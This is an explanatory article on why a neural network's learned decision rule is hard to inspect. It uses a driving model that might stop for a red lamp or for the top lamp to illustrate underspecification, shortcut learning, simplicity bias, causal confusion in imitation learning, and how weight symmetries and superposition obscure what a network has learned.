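# Red light or top lamp: why a neural network's decision rule is hard to inspect

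## The question: does the model stop for red or for the top lamp?

A driving model is a computer program that turns what a car's sensors record into driving commands. In the simplest case, it takes an image from a forward-facing camera and outputs either "stop" or "go". Suppose engineers build such a model from many hours of footage of people driving around a city, and it stops at every red light and goes at every green one. The model could be responding to the color of the lit lamp or to its position, because the red lamp on an ordinary traffic signal is also the top lamp. Every image in the footage with a lit red lamp has a lit top lamp, so a model that responded only to position would have the same perfect record.

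The car is imaginary, and the example leaves out yellow lamps, which would add cases without changing the problem.

### How a network comes to stop at all

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of very many small, similar calculations. It receives a camera image as a list of numbers, usually three per pixel, for the amounts of red, green and blue light. An image of 1,280 by 720 pixels comes to about 2.8 million numbers. The network's units are arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers x₁ to xₙ from the layer before it, multiplies each by its own weight (w₁ to wₙ), adds the products and a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function f, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). The last layer produces a single number, which the engineers read as "stop" above some threshold and "go" below it.

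The multipliers w are the weights, and engineers usually count the added constant b among them. The weights determine what the function does with an image, so two networks with the same layout of units can behave quite differently.

Training sets the network's weights. They start out random, so the first outputs are useless. Each training example pairs an image with a right answer, which here is what the human driver did at that moment. The training program runs the image through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and works out for each weight whether a slight increase or decrease would reduce the error. It then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process many times with new images. The program uses only the pixels and the driver's action, and nothing in it refers to lamps, to red or to the top position.

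In end-to-end training, engineers train one network to go from the raw input to the final output, with no hand-written steps between. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with the modular approach, in which separate programs for perception, localisation, planning and control each pass their results to the next. A modular car might have a detector that outputs "red lamp lit" and a line of code that brakes on that message. If the car ran a light, an engineer could check the detector's output and find the fault there. An end-to-end network has no such message, and the survey lists the difficulty of explaining the network's decisions among the main drawbacks of the approach.

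They also write that engineers get, in return, a network that can use whatever information helps, because nobody has decided in advance what it may use. In their example, a network could detect a hidden car at night from its headlights reflecting off other objects, while a modular system that reduces the scene to a list of detected objects would have discarded that reflection. The network can also use the height of a lamp on its pole.

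### Two cues and four rules

A cue is a property of the input that predicts the right answer. The lamp's colour and its position are both cues. Real footage contains others, such as the brake lights of the car ahead or traffic crossing in front, but these two are enough to show the difficulty.

A decision rule is how a model's output depends on its input, over all possible inputs and not only those in the training data. Two models can therefore give the same output on every image they have ever received and still have different decision rules, because their outputs would differ on some image that nobody has tried.

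If colour and position are the only cues, four rules fit the imaginary car's record. Under the colour rule, the model stops if the lit lamp is red. Under the position rule, it stops if the lit lamp is the top one. Under the either-cue rule, it stops if the lit lamp is red or at the top, and under the both-cue rule, it stops only if the lit lamp is both red and at the top.

| Rule | Red on top | Green at the bottom | Green on top | Red at the bottom |
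|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | stop | go | go | stop |
| Position | stop | go | stop | go |
| Either-cue | stop | go | stop | stop |
| Both-cue | stop | go | go | go |

The four rules agree on an ordinary signal, which shows only red on top and green at the bottom. If r means "the lit lamp is red" and t means "the lit lamp is the top one", then r and t are either both true or both false on such a signal, so "r", "t", "r or t" and "r and t" all have the same truth value. No amount of footage of this kind of signal can therefore distinguish the rules.

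The list of four rules is also complete. Two yes-or-no cues can combine in four ways. The footage fixes the answer for two of these combinations, and either answer is possible for each of the other two, so there are two times two rules.

### Where the rules part on real roads

Regulations put red at the top. Caltrans' *Traffic Control Signal Indications* (2026), the signal chapter of California's road manual, requires every vertical signal to have its red lamps above all yellow and green ones. Early signals had no such order. According to Chromaphobe's *Designing a Colorblind-Friendly Traffic Light*, a video essay by a colour-blind author, the electric signals of the 1920s had only two bulbs for a whole intersection. Each bulb lit a red lens for one street and a green lens for the other, so when the top light was red on the main street, it was green on the cross street. A network trained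 on footage of these signals would have had to use something other than position to decide when to stop.

One traffic signal still has its green lamp above its red one. It hangs at the corner of Tompkins Street and Milton Avenue in Syracuse, New York, in Tipperary Hill, a neighbourhood where many Irish immigrants settled. The local story is that in the 1920s boys from Irish families, angry that British red was above Irish green, threw stones at the red lens until the city gave in. Sean Kirst, a Syracuse columnist who has searched the old records, found no document that establishes the stone-throwing and no newspaper mention of the green-over-red light before 1949. The William G. Pomeroy Foundation's *Green on Top*, the web entry for a roadside marker at the corner, classifies the story as folklore. The signal was still there on St Patrick's Day in 2026, when Kirst joined the crowd around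 it.

Cars following the four rules would all have obeyed every light on the way to Syracuse, but they behave differently at that corner, as the last two columns of the table show. The car with the colour rule still drives correctly. The car with the position rule stops at green and drives through red. The car with the both-cue rule drives through on either lamp, so it also runs the red light. The car with the either-cue rule stays stopped whichever lamp is lit, which is a nuisance and could get it hit from behind, but does not send it into crossing traffic.

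Horizontal signals are a stronger reason to worry about a whole fleet than one odd signal, because they are far more common. Motor1, a motoring site, lists Texas, Florida, Nebraska and New Mexico as states where drivers often meet them. An official of Austin's transport department gave two reasons for using them in Axios' *Why Austin's traffic lights are horizontal* (2022). They leave more clearance for tall vehicles, and they catch less wind because they lie in line with the arm that holds them. Caltrans allows horizontal and vertical signals on the same approach to an intersection if they hang far enough apart.

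On a horizontal signal, the colour rule works as before, but the effect of the position rule depends on what the network counts as the top lamp. If a lamp counts as the top one when no other lamp is above it, every lamp on a horizontal signal qualifies, and the car stops at green. If a lamp counts only when two dark lamps are below it, none qualifies, and the car drives through red. These two versions of the position rule always agree on an ordinary three-lamp vertical signal, so the car's behaviour there can't show which one the network uses.

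If engineers added footage of horizontal signals from Austin, position would still predict the answer, because Caltrans and the federal manual behind it put red at the left end. A network could pass every test in Texas by responding to "top or leftmost". That rule would fail in Japan, where traffic keeps left and, as Chromaphobe reports, the order runs from right to left. In parts of Canada, the lamps also differ in shape. Axios describes horizontal signals there with a square red lamp, a diamond-shaped yellow one and a round green one. If shape always goes along with colour and position in the footage, the footage covers only two of the eight possible combinations of the three cues, and the number of rules that fit rises from four to 64.

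Some standard signals have only one lamp, so their lamps have no order. For example, Caltrans permits a single green arrow that stays lit all the time for a movement that never has to stop. The arrow has no lamp above it, so a network using the first version of the position rule would stop there and never proceed.

### Drivers who go by position

Some people also drive by the position rule. Caltrans says the lamps have a fixed order so that road users with deficient colour vision can identify the lit colour by its place. *Colour vision restrictions for driving* (Tan, Wongsawad and colleagues, 2023) puts the prevalence of inborn colour vision deficiency at about 8% of men and 0.4% of women. *Chromaphobe* gives a first-person account of reciting "top is stop" on the way to an intersection. A passenger who watched such a driver at ordinary signals could not tell him from one who goes by colour.

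It is harder to say how well colour-deficient drivers can rely on the position of the lamps. Tan and colleagues report that these drivers have trouble telling signals apart and confuse them with street lamps, but find no higher risk of crashing, and suggest that the standard order of the lamps partly explains this. *Dissociation between red and white stimulus perception*, an article on people who lack the receptor for red light, describes the accident studies as divided. Even if colour-deficient drivers had no more crashes than others, that would not show that position is enough by itself. Colour deficiency ranges from mild to complete colour blindness, so many of these drivers still get some help from colour, and Tan and colleagues cite research that some of them drive less often and prefer daylight.

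Drivers cannot always rely on position. At night the unlit lamps and the housing can be invisible, leaving only a point of light and nothing to judge its position against. Chromaphobe adds the single flashing lamp, which may be red or amber and has no neighbours to compare it with. A network that used the position rule would have the same problem with a camera image of either scene. Position is less clearly a problem with horizontal signals. Regulation fixes the order of their lamps too, so colour-blind drivers who have learned it can tell which end is green, although Axios quotes a Texan maker of traffic equipment who claims they cannot.

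Training could therefore reasonably produce the position rule. The rule uses a cue that road engineers provide to help drivers read signals, and it gives the right answer on nearly every vertical signal. The imaginary car's engineers would still want to know whether the car had learned this rule before sending it to Syracuse or Austin.

### Three questions in one

"Why did the car stop?" can mean several things, and an answer to one of them can easily pass for an answer to another.

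Identifying which region of the image mattered can show whether the decision depended on the signal or on the brake lights of the car in front. This is useful because a car that stops only when the car ahead stops is dangerous on an empty road. But if the region is the lit lamp, all four rules would fit that result, because on an ordinary signal the lit lamp is a single patch of pixels that is both red and at the top.

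A different question is whether that region mattered because of its colour, position, brightness or shape. These properties occur together, so an answer has to separate their effects, and sometimes no single property is the answer. Under the either-cue rule, for example, either the colour or the position of an ordinary red light would have been enough on its own to stop the car.

Knowing why a model made one decision is also not enough to predict its others. At Tipperary Hill, where the red lamp is at the bottom, a car with the either-cue rule stops at red because of the colour, since the lit lamp is not the top one. An engineer who proved this would be right about that stop, but the proof would not show that the same car will stay put when the light turns green.

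The question about the decision rule is therefore a separate one, about what the model would do on inputs it has never seen. Engineers can partly answer it by testing a conflict input, an image on which the two cues call for different answers, such as a green lamp on top. The model's outputs on images with green on top and red at the bottom would show which row of the table it follows on those images. They would not show what it does with three lamps side by side, which a car driving to Austin also needs to handle correctly.

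## Why training does not settle which cue the model uses

All four rules give the right answer on every image of an ordinary signal, so the training error cannot distinguish between them. Yet every training run ends with one set of weights, which amounts to one rule, so something besides the footage must determine which rule the model learns. A model with only two weights can show how this happens.

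### A model with two weights

Suppose the model receives two numbers in place of an image. The number r is +1 if the lit lamp is red and −1 if it is green. The number t is +1 if the lit lamp is at the top and −1 if it is at the bottom. The right answer y is +1 for "stop" and −1 for "go". The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results:

f = w₁r + w₂t

The car stops if f is above zero. The loss, which measures error, is half the squared difference between the output and the right answer, ½(f − y)². On an ordinary signal, r and t both equal y, so f = (w₁ + w₂)y. Because y² is always 1, the loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² whether the lamp is red or green.

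The loss therefore depends only on the sum of the weights, and any pair that adds up to 1 fits the footage perfectly. The pair (1, 0) uses only colour, and (0, 1) uses only position. The pair (3, −2) also fits, although its negative weight means that the top position counts towards going.

The training procedure described earlier is called gradient descent. It changes each weight by an amount proportional to the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Here the slope is w₁ + w₂ − 1 for both weights, so both always change by the same amount. If they start at zero and the step size is 0.1, both rise to 0.1, then to 0.18, and so on towards 0.5. With weights of (0.5, 0.5), the output for a green lamp on top is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, which is exactly on the threshold. The output for a red lamp at the bottom is also 0.

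The two weights always change by the same amount, so the difference w₁ − w₂ keeps its starting value throughout training. A model that starts at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3). Its output for a green lamp on top is −0.4, so the car goes, as it would under the colour rule. If the model starts at (−0.1, 0.3) instead, it ends at (0.3, 0.7) and the car stops at the same lamp. Both starting pairs add up to 0.2, so the loss follows the same curve down to zero in both runs. Engineers normally start the weights at random, so which rule the model learns depends on the random draw.

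Any threshold between −1 and +1 handles every ordinary signal correctly, but the choice of threshold also affects which rule the model follows. If the (0.7, 0.3) model has a threshold of 0.5, the car goes at both conflict inputs, which is the both-cue rule. If the threshold is −0.5, the car stops at both, which is the either-cue rule.

### Doubling one input

Suppose the designers code colour as +2 or −2 and leave position as it was. The output becomes 2w₁r + w₂t, and the loss on ordinary signals becomes ½(2w₁ + w₂ − 1)². A change in w₁ now affects the output twice as much as an equal change in w₂, so the slope for w₁ is twice the slope for w₂. If both weights start at zero, w₁ stays at twice w₂ until the loss reaches zero at (0.4, 0.2). Colour then contributes 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 to the output and position contributes 0.2. The ratio is four to one because the colour input and its weight are each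 twice as large as those for position. If colour were coded as +3 or −3, the ratio would be nine to one.

For a green lamp on top, this model's output is −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6, and the car goes. If the designers double the position input instead of the color input, the output is +0.6 and the car stops at green.

| Colour input | Position input | Starting weights | Final weights | Output for green on top |
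|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | ±1 | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 (on the threshold) |
| ±1 | ±1 | (0.3, −0.1) | (0.7, 0.3) | −0.4 (go) |
| ±1 | ±1 | (−0.1, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7) | +0.4 (stop) |
| ±2 | ±1 | (0, 0) | (0.4, 0.2) | −0.6 (go) |
| ±1 | ±2 | (0, 0) | (0.2, 0.4) | +0.6 (stop) |
| ±2 | ±1 | (0, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.6) | +0.2 (stop) |

The model learns to use the more strongly encoded cue unless its starting point favors the other cue enough to outweigh that advantage, as in the last row. The calculation does not include which cue the designers intended.

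Nobody gives a real driving model colour and position as separate numbers. The strength of each cue depends on the camera, the light and the network's architecture. For example, a camera can overexpose a bright lamp so its centre looks almost white, which weakens the colour cue and leaves the position cue intact.

### Underspecification

The two-weight model has two unknowns but only one equation, w₁ + w₂ = 1. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) uses the example of a system with more unknowns than equations to explain underspecification, where many different decision rules fit the training and test data equally well. Training returns one of these rules, and arbitrary choices such as the starting weights can determine which.

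D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, early infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early case counts determine this growth rate but not β and D separately. A β of 0.3 per day with a D of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2. At the peak, about 30% of the population is ill in the first epidemic and under 5% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model to early counts by gradient descent, the starting value of D determined the forecast. Forecasts that fitted the early data identically could have peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

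A case from genetics is closer to the traffic light, because its cues nearly always occur together. Researchers predict some traits from genetic variants, many of which are so closely correlated that researchers sort them into groups and use only one from each. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure, each using a different selection from the groups. All did about equally well on British people like those in the training data. On a "non-British" group, their accuracy varied far more, and their ranking barely correlated with their ranking on the British group (0.135, where 1 would mean identical order).

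The effect also appears in large networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, on ImageNet photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights. All scored close to 75.9% on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. On ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, two copies disagreed on 51% of the photographs on average, compared with about 25% for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Copies with nearly the same test score had therefore learned different rules. These results don't identify the cues that any copy used, because pixelation does not set two known cues against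 each other.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the misleading cue improves the test score. One network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph did not show, so a network may have needed the marks to get the best score. At an ordinary traffic signal, by contrast, the colour rule scores as well as any other. A network could learn the rule the engineers want without losing accuracy, but they could not tell from the score that it had.

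### Shortcuts and the held-out test set

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data but fails where the intended rule would succeed. If the engineers meant the car to stop for red, the position rule is a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) demonstrates the problem with a small network that sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was in the top right or bottom left and every moon was in one of the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy dropped to chance when location no longer predicted shape, because it had learned to sort by location. It could also have passed the original test by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars.

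Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights across the whole image, could not have taken this shortcut. A driving model with that design could still learn the position rule. A lamp's place within its housing is a local pattern, such as a bright disc with two dark discs below it, and a convolutional network can detect that pattern anywhere in the image.

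Engineers usually set aside a random part of their footage and test the finished model on it. This test can reveal that a model has only memorised its training images. It cannot detect the position rule, because the held-out images come from the same roads and colour agrees with position in them too. In the two-weight model, every pair of weights that adds up to 1 has zero error on such a test set, however large it is. Even if one signal image in a million showed a green lamp on top, a test set of 10,000 signal images would have only about a 1% chance of containing one, and a mistake on it would lower the score by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

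Testing a network on data from a new place can reveal a shortcut if cues that coincided in training no longer coincide there. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and based its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there. But a new place reveals a shortcut only if it separates the cue the network uses from the intended one. Testing in Texas, where some traffic lights are horizontal with red on the left, would not expose a car that responds to the "top or leftmost" lamp instead of the red one.

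### Which cue tends to win

If only the random start mattered, models would learn to use colour about as often as position. The doubled input suggests that the odds are usually uneven, and experiments on larger networks support this.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks on images in which colour and shape each predicted the right answer perfectly. They then tested how well a linear formula could recover each property from a network's activations, the numbers its units produce for a given image. The formula recovered colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. In some layers, shape was even harder to recover than before training. When they paired shape with texture instead, shape was easier to recover than texture. In both pairings, the cue that was easier to recover after training was also easier to recover from networks with random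 weights.

This does not show that a car would respond to red. Researchers can recover a property from the activations even if it has no effect on the output. The objects also appeared at random places, so colour and position were never competing cues.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary between the two answers. If every positive example has a high value of some input and every negative example a low one, a single cut is enough. If positive and negative examples alternate in five bands along the scale, the boundary needs four cuts. They trained networks on data with one single-cut cue and many banded ones, each of which predicted the answer perfectly. To find out which cues a network used, they shuffled a cue's values among the examples, so that it no longer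 predicted anything, and measured how much accuracy fell. Shuffling the simple cue reduced the networks to guessing, while shuffling all the banded cues made no difference, even in a test with 249 of them. The networks could use the banded cues, since they reached 100% accuracy with them once the simple cue was gone.

The same happened with images. Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten 0 above every photograph of a car and a 1 above every photograph of a truck. Four standard networks learned to use only the digit, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone. In a further test, the simple cue predicted the label only 95% of the time, while the banded cues always predicted it. The networks still used only the simple cue and reached only about 95% accuracy. Combining several networks did not fix this, nor did adversarial training, which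 uses inputs altered to cause mistakes.

Shah and colleagues designed these cues to differ sharply in simplicity, and only conjecture that the effect is as extreme elsewhere. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that such work relied on partly artificial data because it lacked a general definition of a feature. They rigorously define features for networks with a single hidden layer (one layer of units between input and output) and establish the bias in those networks. Whether colour or position is the simpler cue in real driving images is a separate question, and the answer could depend on the camera and the distance to the signal.

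Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, study the setup closest to the doubled input. They distinguish a cue's reliability, or how well it predicts the answer, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. In their artificial data, one cue was right 90% of the time, and they varied how reliable the other was and how strongly it was encoded. When the less reliable cue was encoded strongly enough, networks relied on it more than on the other cue. Deeper networks relied more on the strongly encoded cue than shallow ones did.

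They also mathematically analysed a simplified network with one hidden layer. This network relies more on the cue for which the strength of the cue in the input, multiplied by a number that rises with its reliability, is larger. That number is about 1.28 for a cue that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time. The network therefore relies more on the less reliable cue once that cue's encoding is about 1.24 times as strong as the other's. The analysis rests on several approximations, so this figure is only a rough guide.

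The two-weight model shows this bias even though it is linear, meaning that it only multiplies and adds. In their experiments, linear networks showed little of the bias, and such networks are unbiased by the different measure of reliance used in their proofs. The experimental results differ because their two cues sometimes disagreed during training, which gives a linear model a single best fit regardless of the scale of its inputs. On ordinary signals, colour and position never disagree, so many fits are equally good and the scale determines which one the model learns.

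In images, a cue can be more available because it covers more pixels. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square in each picture and let the colour of each predict the answer. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network relied too heavily on the circle, even if the square was the better predictor. They found a similar effect when they trained a network to classify birds photographed against land or water, as it relied too much on the background. Enlarging the bird, or removing patches or colour from the background, improved accuracy on birds in the "wrong" surroundings. In a driving image, the back of the car ahead is often much larger than a traffic lamp, so the traffic ahead may be a likelier shortcut than the lamp's position.

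### When the driver's own actions leave a trace

Footage of human driving contains another kind of misleading cue. In behavioural cloning, engineers train a model to reproduce an expert's action for each input, as they did with the imaginary car. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two such models. One receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, and the other receives the same image with the dashboard masked. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because braking lasts for many frames, the light is on in most of the frames in which the driver is braking, and the model that receives it can reach a low error with the rule "brake when the light is on". This rule fails on the road because the light comes on only after the model brakes, so a model that waits for the light never starts braking. The model with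 the masked dashboard drives better, although it receives less information.

The dashboard light is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five simulated tasks: a car that has to climb a hill, a hopping robot, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. Networks of identical design learned from the same demonstrations, either with or without an extra input that showed the expert's previous action. In the Atari games, this input was a small number on the screen. All the networks had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. The networks without the extra input approached the expert's scores as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations or never reached that level. In Pong, the network with the extra input had the lower error on held-out demonstrations but did worse in the game.

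De Haan and colleagues cite a similar result from an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game GTA-V, in which choosing between two models by test error would have selected the worse driver. The model that also received the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than the one that did not. But in the simulator it covered little more than half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4 on average, with a wide spread).

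De Haan and colleagues propose letting the model act and observing the results. They train one network that works with any subset of its inputs switched off. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ subsets, and each is a hypothesis about which inputs influence the expert. They run the network in the task with various subsets, record the total score, and use linear regression to estimate how much each input helps or hurts, so they don't have to try every subset. If an expert is available, they can instead ask the expert what to do in situations where the network's choices differ most between subsets. Using trial runs, the method identified the true causes in the hill and hopping tasks after tens of attempts. In Pong and UpNDown, it performed as well as comparable networks that had never received the extra input.

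The method needs each input number to stand for one property, and camera pixels do not. For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues first trained another network to compress each frame into 30 or 50 numbers, which reduced performance somewhat. Asking the expert did not work in those games. Trial runs would also be dangerous on a road, because some subsets leave out inputs the driver needs.

Even safe trial runs on ordinary roads would not show whether the model uses the traffic light's colour or the lamp's position. When the model drives, the dashboard light follows the model's own actions, so it is no longer a reliable sign of when to brake. But the red lamp is still at the top of the traffic light, so a version that uses only colour and a version that uses only position would earn the same score.

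Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, treat this problem as one of a broader family in which hidden factors affect both the model's input and the expert's recorded actions. They point out that demonstrations generally cannot identify the expert's rule without further assumptions, so they assume that random disturbances add to the expert's action and that disturbances far enough apart in time are independent. Under these assumptions, older parts of a recording can help separate the expert's rule from the disturbance, and their method outperformed earlier ones in simulated tasks. Neither assumption would separate colour from position, because the two cues agree on ordinary signals even without any disturbance.

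### How far more varied footage helps

Varied footage settles which cue the two-weight model uses. If the engineers add an image of a green lamp on top, with "go" as the right answer, the weights must satisfy −w₁ + w₂ = −1 as well as w₁ + w₂ = 1, and only (1, 0) satisfies both. With a step size of 0.1, one such image moves the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4), which is enough to make the car go at green on top. The model that had settled at (0.3, 0.7) needs two such images.

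Large networks do not respond so readily. Hermann and colleagues trained networks on artificial data in which the cues sometimes disagreed, and the networks still relied too much on the strongly encoded cue. More disagreement did help with the bird photographs, where the network did better on mismatched images the less often the background had matched the bird during training. So adding a few minutes of footage from Tipperary Hill to many hours of ordinary driving might have little effect, and engineers would have to test whether it had worked.

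Adding more data helps less than adding more varied data. Geirhos and colleagues observe that shortcuts persist in very large datasets, because a larger dataset usually has the same systematic biases. D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 copies of a bigger network first trained on 300 million images. These copies scored an average of 55.5% on pixelated photographs, far better than the ResNet-50 copies, and differed less from one another. But the standard deviation of their scores was still about 0.8 points on pixelated photographs, compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones.

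Balancing the data has limits too. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a bias towards simplicity can widen performance gaps between groups even when every group is equally represented and there is no obvious shortcut, because some groups are more complex for the model than others. Training on equal amounts of footage of vertical and horizontal signals would therefore not guarantee equal performance on both.

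The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of cues. Ten yes-or-no cues can combine in 1,024 ways. If the footage covered all but 24 of them, about 16.8 million rules (2²⁴) would still fit. A model that can only add up its cues, like the one with two weights, would need far fewer examples because its design already excludes most of those rules. Engineers use deep networks partly because they can learn more kinds of rules, but this means they need more data or other assumptions about the rule. Engineers can also deliberately collect exceptions only to cues they have noticed. For example, they can look for a green lamp above a red one because they know that colour and position usually go together.

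## Why the rule cannot be read from the weights

The engineers have a copy of every weight in their network, so nothing about it is secret. With some other programs that recognise traffic lights, they could tell which cue the program uses from a copy alone.

### Detectors that anyone can read

Programmers used to write signal detectors by hand. *Detection and Classification of Industrial Signal Lights for Factory Floors* (Nilsson, Jakobsen and Alonso-Fernandez, 2020) describes two. One finds bright spots with the shape and proportions of a lens, then finds the housing around them, and reports red, yellow or green depending on whether the bright spot is at the top, middle or bottom. The other identifies the colour by applying thresholds to the red, yellow and green parts of the image. The claimed accuracy was 97% for the position detector and 90% for the colour detector, but these figures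 come from separate studies, so they do not show that position is the better cue.

*AnchorReasoning* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a dataset of annotated driving scenes, publishes a colour detector in full. The detector keeps only the bright pixels of a traffic light. A pixel counts as red if its hue, on a circular scale from 0 to 180, is between 0 and 25 or between 160 and 180, and as green if its hue is between 50 and 95. Each colour also has a minimum saturation and brightness. The detector reports a colour if at least ten pixels qualify and they make up at least 0.5% of those it examined.

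This program agreed with human labels on 97.81% of 11,318 lights. It was weak on yellow lights, finding only 42% of them in one test set. Looser thresholds raised that to 87%, but the program then reported so many red lights as yellow that only 6% of its yellow reports were right. Bao and colleagues kept the stricter thresholds and had people label the yellow lights. An engineer can trace a mistake in a program like this to a particular number and try a different one.

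Anyone can also predict how the two kinds of detector would behave in Syracuse without going there. The hue thresholds do not depend on a lamp's position, so the hue program would report the green lamp on top as green, while the position detector would report it as red. But a network trained on the hue program's labels could still learn the position rule.

Nilsson and colleagues trained networks to classify the coloured lamps on factory machines and reached about 99% accuracy. Their trained classifier has no line of code that maps a hue or a lamp's position in the stack to a colour.

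### Numbers without names

The two-weight model was readable because its designers had named its inputs, colour and position. In a driving network the inputs are pixels, and beyond the first layer each weight multiplies the output of another unit. Suppose an engineer finds that the weight from unit 212 in the fourth layer to unit 87 in the fifth is 0.31. This means only that unit 87 adds 0.31 times unit 212's output. To find out what unit 212 responds to, the engineer has to look at its incoming weights, which multiply the outputs of units in the third layer, and so on down to the pixels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, makes the general point that people specify how models learn, "but not what they learn".

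The first layer is a partial exception, because its weights multiply pixels and an engineer can display them as a picture. *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this for a network that reads handwritten digits. Some units had weights shaped like a whole digit, such as a 1 leaning left or right. One unit matched the upper half of a 5 and another the lower half. In a driving network, the picture of a unit's weights might contain a red disc, but it would not show whether the decision to stop depends on that unit.

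### One function, many sets of weights

Very different weights can also produce the same decision rule. If an engineer swaps two units in a hidden layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer adds up the same products in a different order. Ten hidden units have 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 possible orders, and the network computes the same function in all of them. For 1,000 units, the number of orders has 2,568 digits.

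A network can also compute the same function with weights of different sizes. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive sums unchanged and turn negative sums into zero. Suppose such a unit computes ReLU(2x + 1) and the next layer multiplies the result by 3. For x = 4, the unit produces 9 and the next layer receives 27. If the engineer multiplies the incoming weight and the constant by 10, the unit produces ReLU(20x + 10) = 90. Dividing the outgoing weight by 10 gives 0.3, and the next layer again receives 27. The same holds for every x and any positive factor, so a large weight does not by itself show that a connection matters.

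Some layers pass their numbers on without a function such as ReLU in between, and there the weights can vary even more without changing the network's output. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that mixing such numbers together and adjusting the following weights to undo the mixing leaves an identical model. Take r and t from the two-weight model, and suppose a layer passes on u = r + t and v = r − t. If the next layer computes 0.5u + 0.5v, the result is r, the pure colour rule, although the equal weights could suggest that the car gives both cues the same importance. If the next layer computes 0.5u − 0.5v, the result is t, the position rule.

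The two cars differ only in the sign of the weight on v. On every ordinary signal, r and t are equal, so v is zero and its weight does not affect what either car does in the footage. An engineer who did not know what v stood for would have no reason to pay special attention to that weight.

These symmetries are the least serious obstacle. Engineers could remove the first two freedoms by listing units in a standard order and scaling their incoming weights to a standard size, but the numbers would still not be labeled with what they represent.

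### One concept in many units, and many concepts in one

If a network had one unit for "red" and another for "top", engineers could follow the weights from those two units to the output. Elhage and colleagues describe an ideal image classifier in which each unit is active for only one visual property. Some units in real vision models come close, such as those that detect curves, but others respond to several unrelated things.

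A network can also represent a single concept as a pattern across many units. This is called distributed representation, and Barez and colleagues trace the idea to work by Geoffrey Hinton in 1986. Geng and colleagues give examples of both complications in ResNet-50, the image-recognition network that D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 times. Two units responded to the noses of springer spaniels, one mostly around the nostrils and the other just above them. Another unit responded both to the doors and windows of churches and to the windscreens of garbage trucks. People named these units by looking at the image regions that activated them, so the names can be wrong. Geng and colleagues describe unit 1196 in one place as responding to the surroundings of a garbage truck and in another as responding to its body.

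Elhage and colleagues attribute some of this mixing to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Each feature has a direction, which is a fixed pattern of activations across the units.

Suppose two units have to store three features: "red lamp", "pedestrian" and "wet road". Their directions can be three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first number in each pair is unit 1's activation and the second is unit 2's. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each unit's activation by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the two products.

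| Present in the image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | "Red lamp" reads | "Pedestrian" reads | "Wet road" reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red lamp | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Pedestrian | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Wet road | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Red lamp and pedestrian | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

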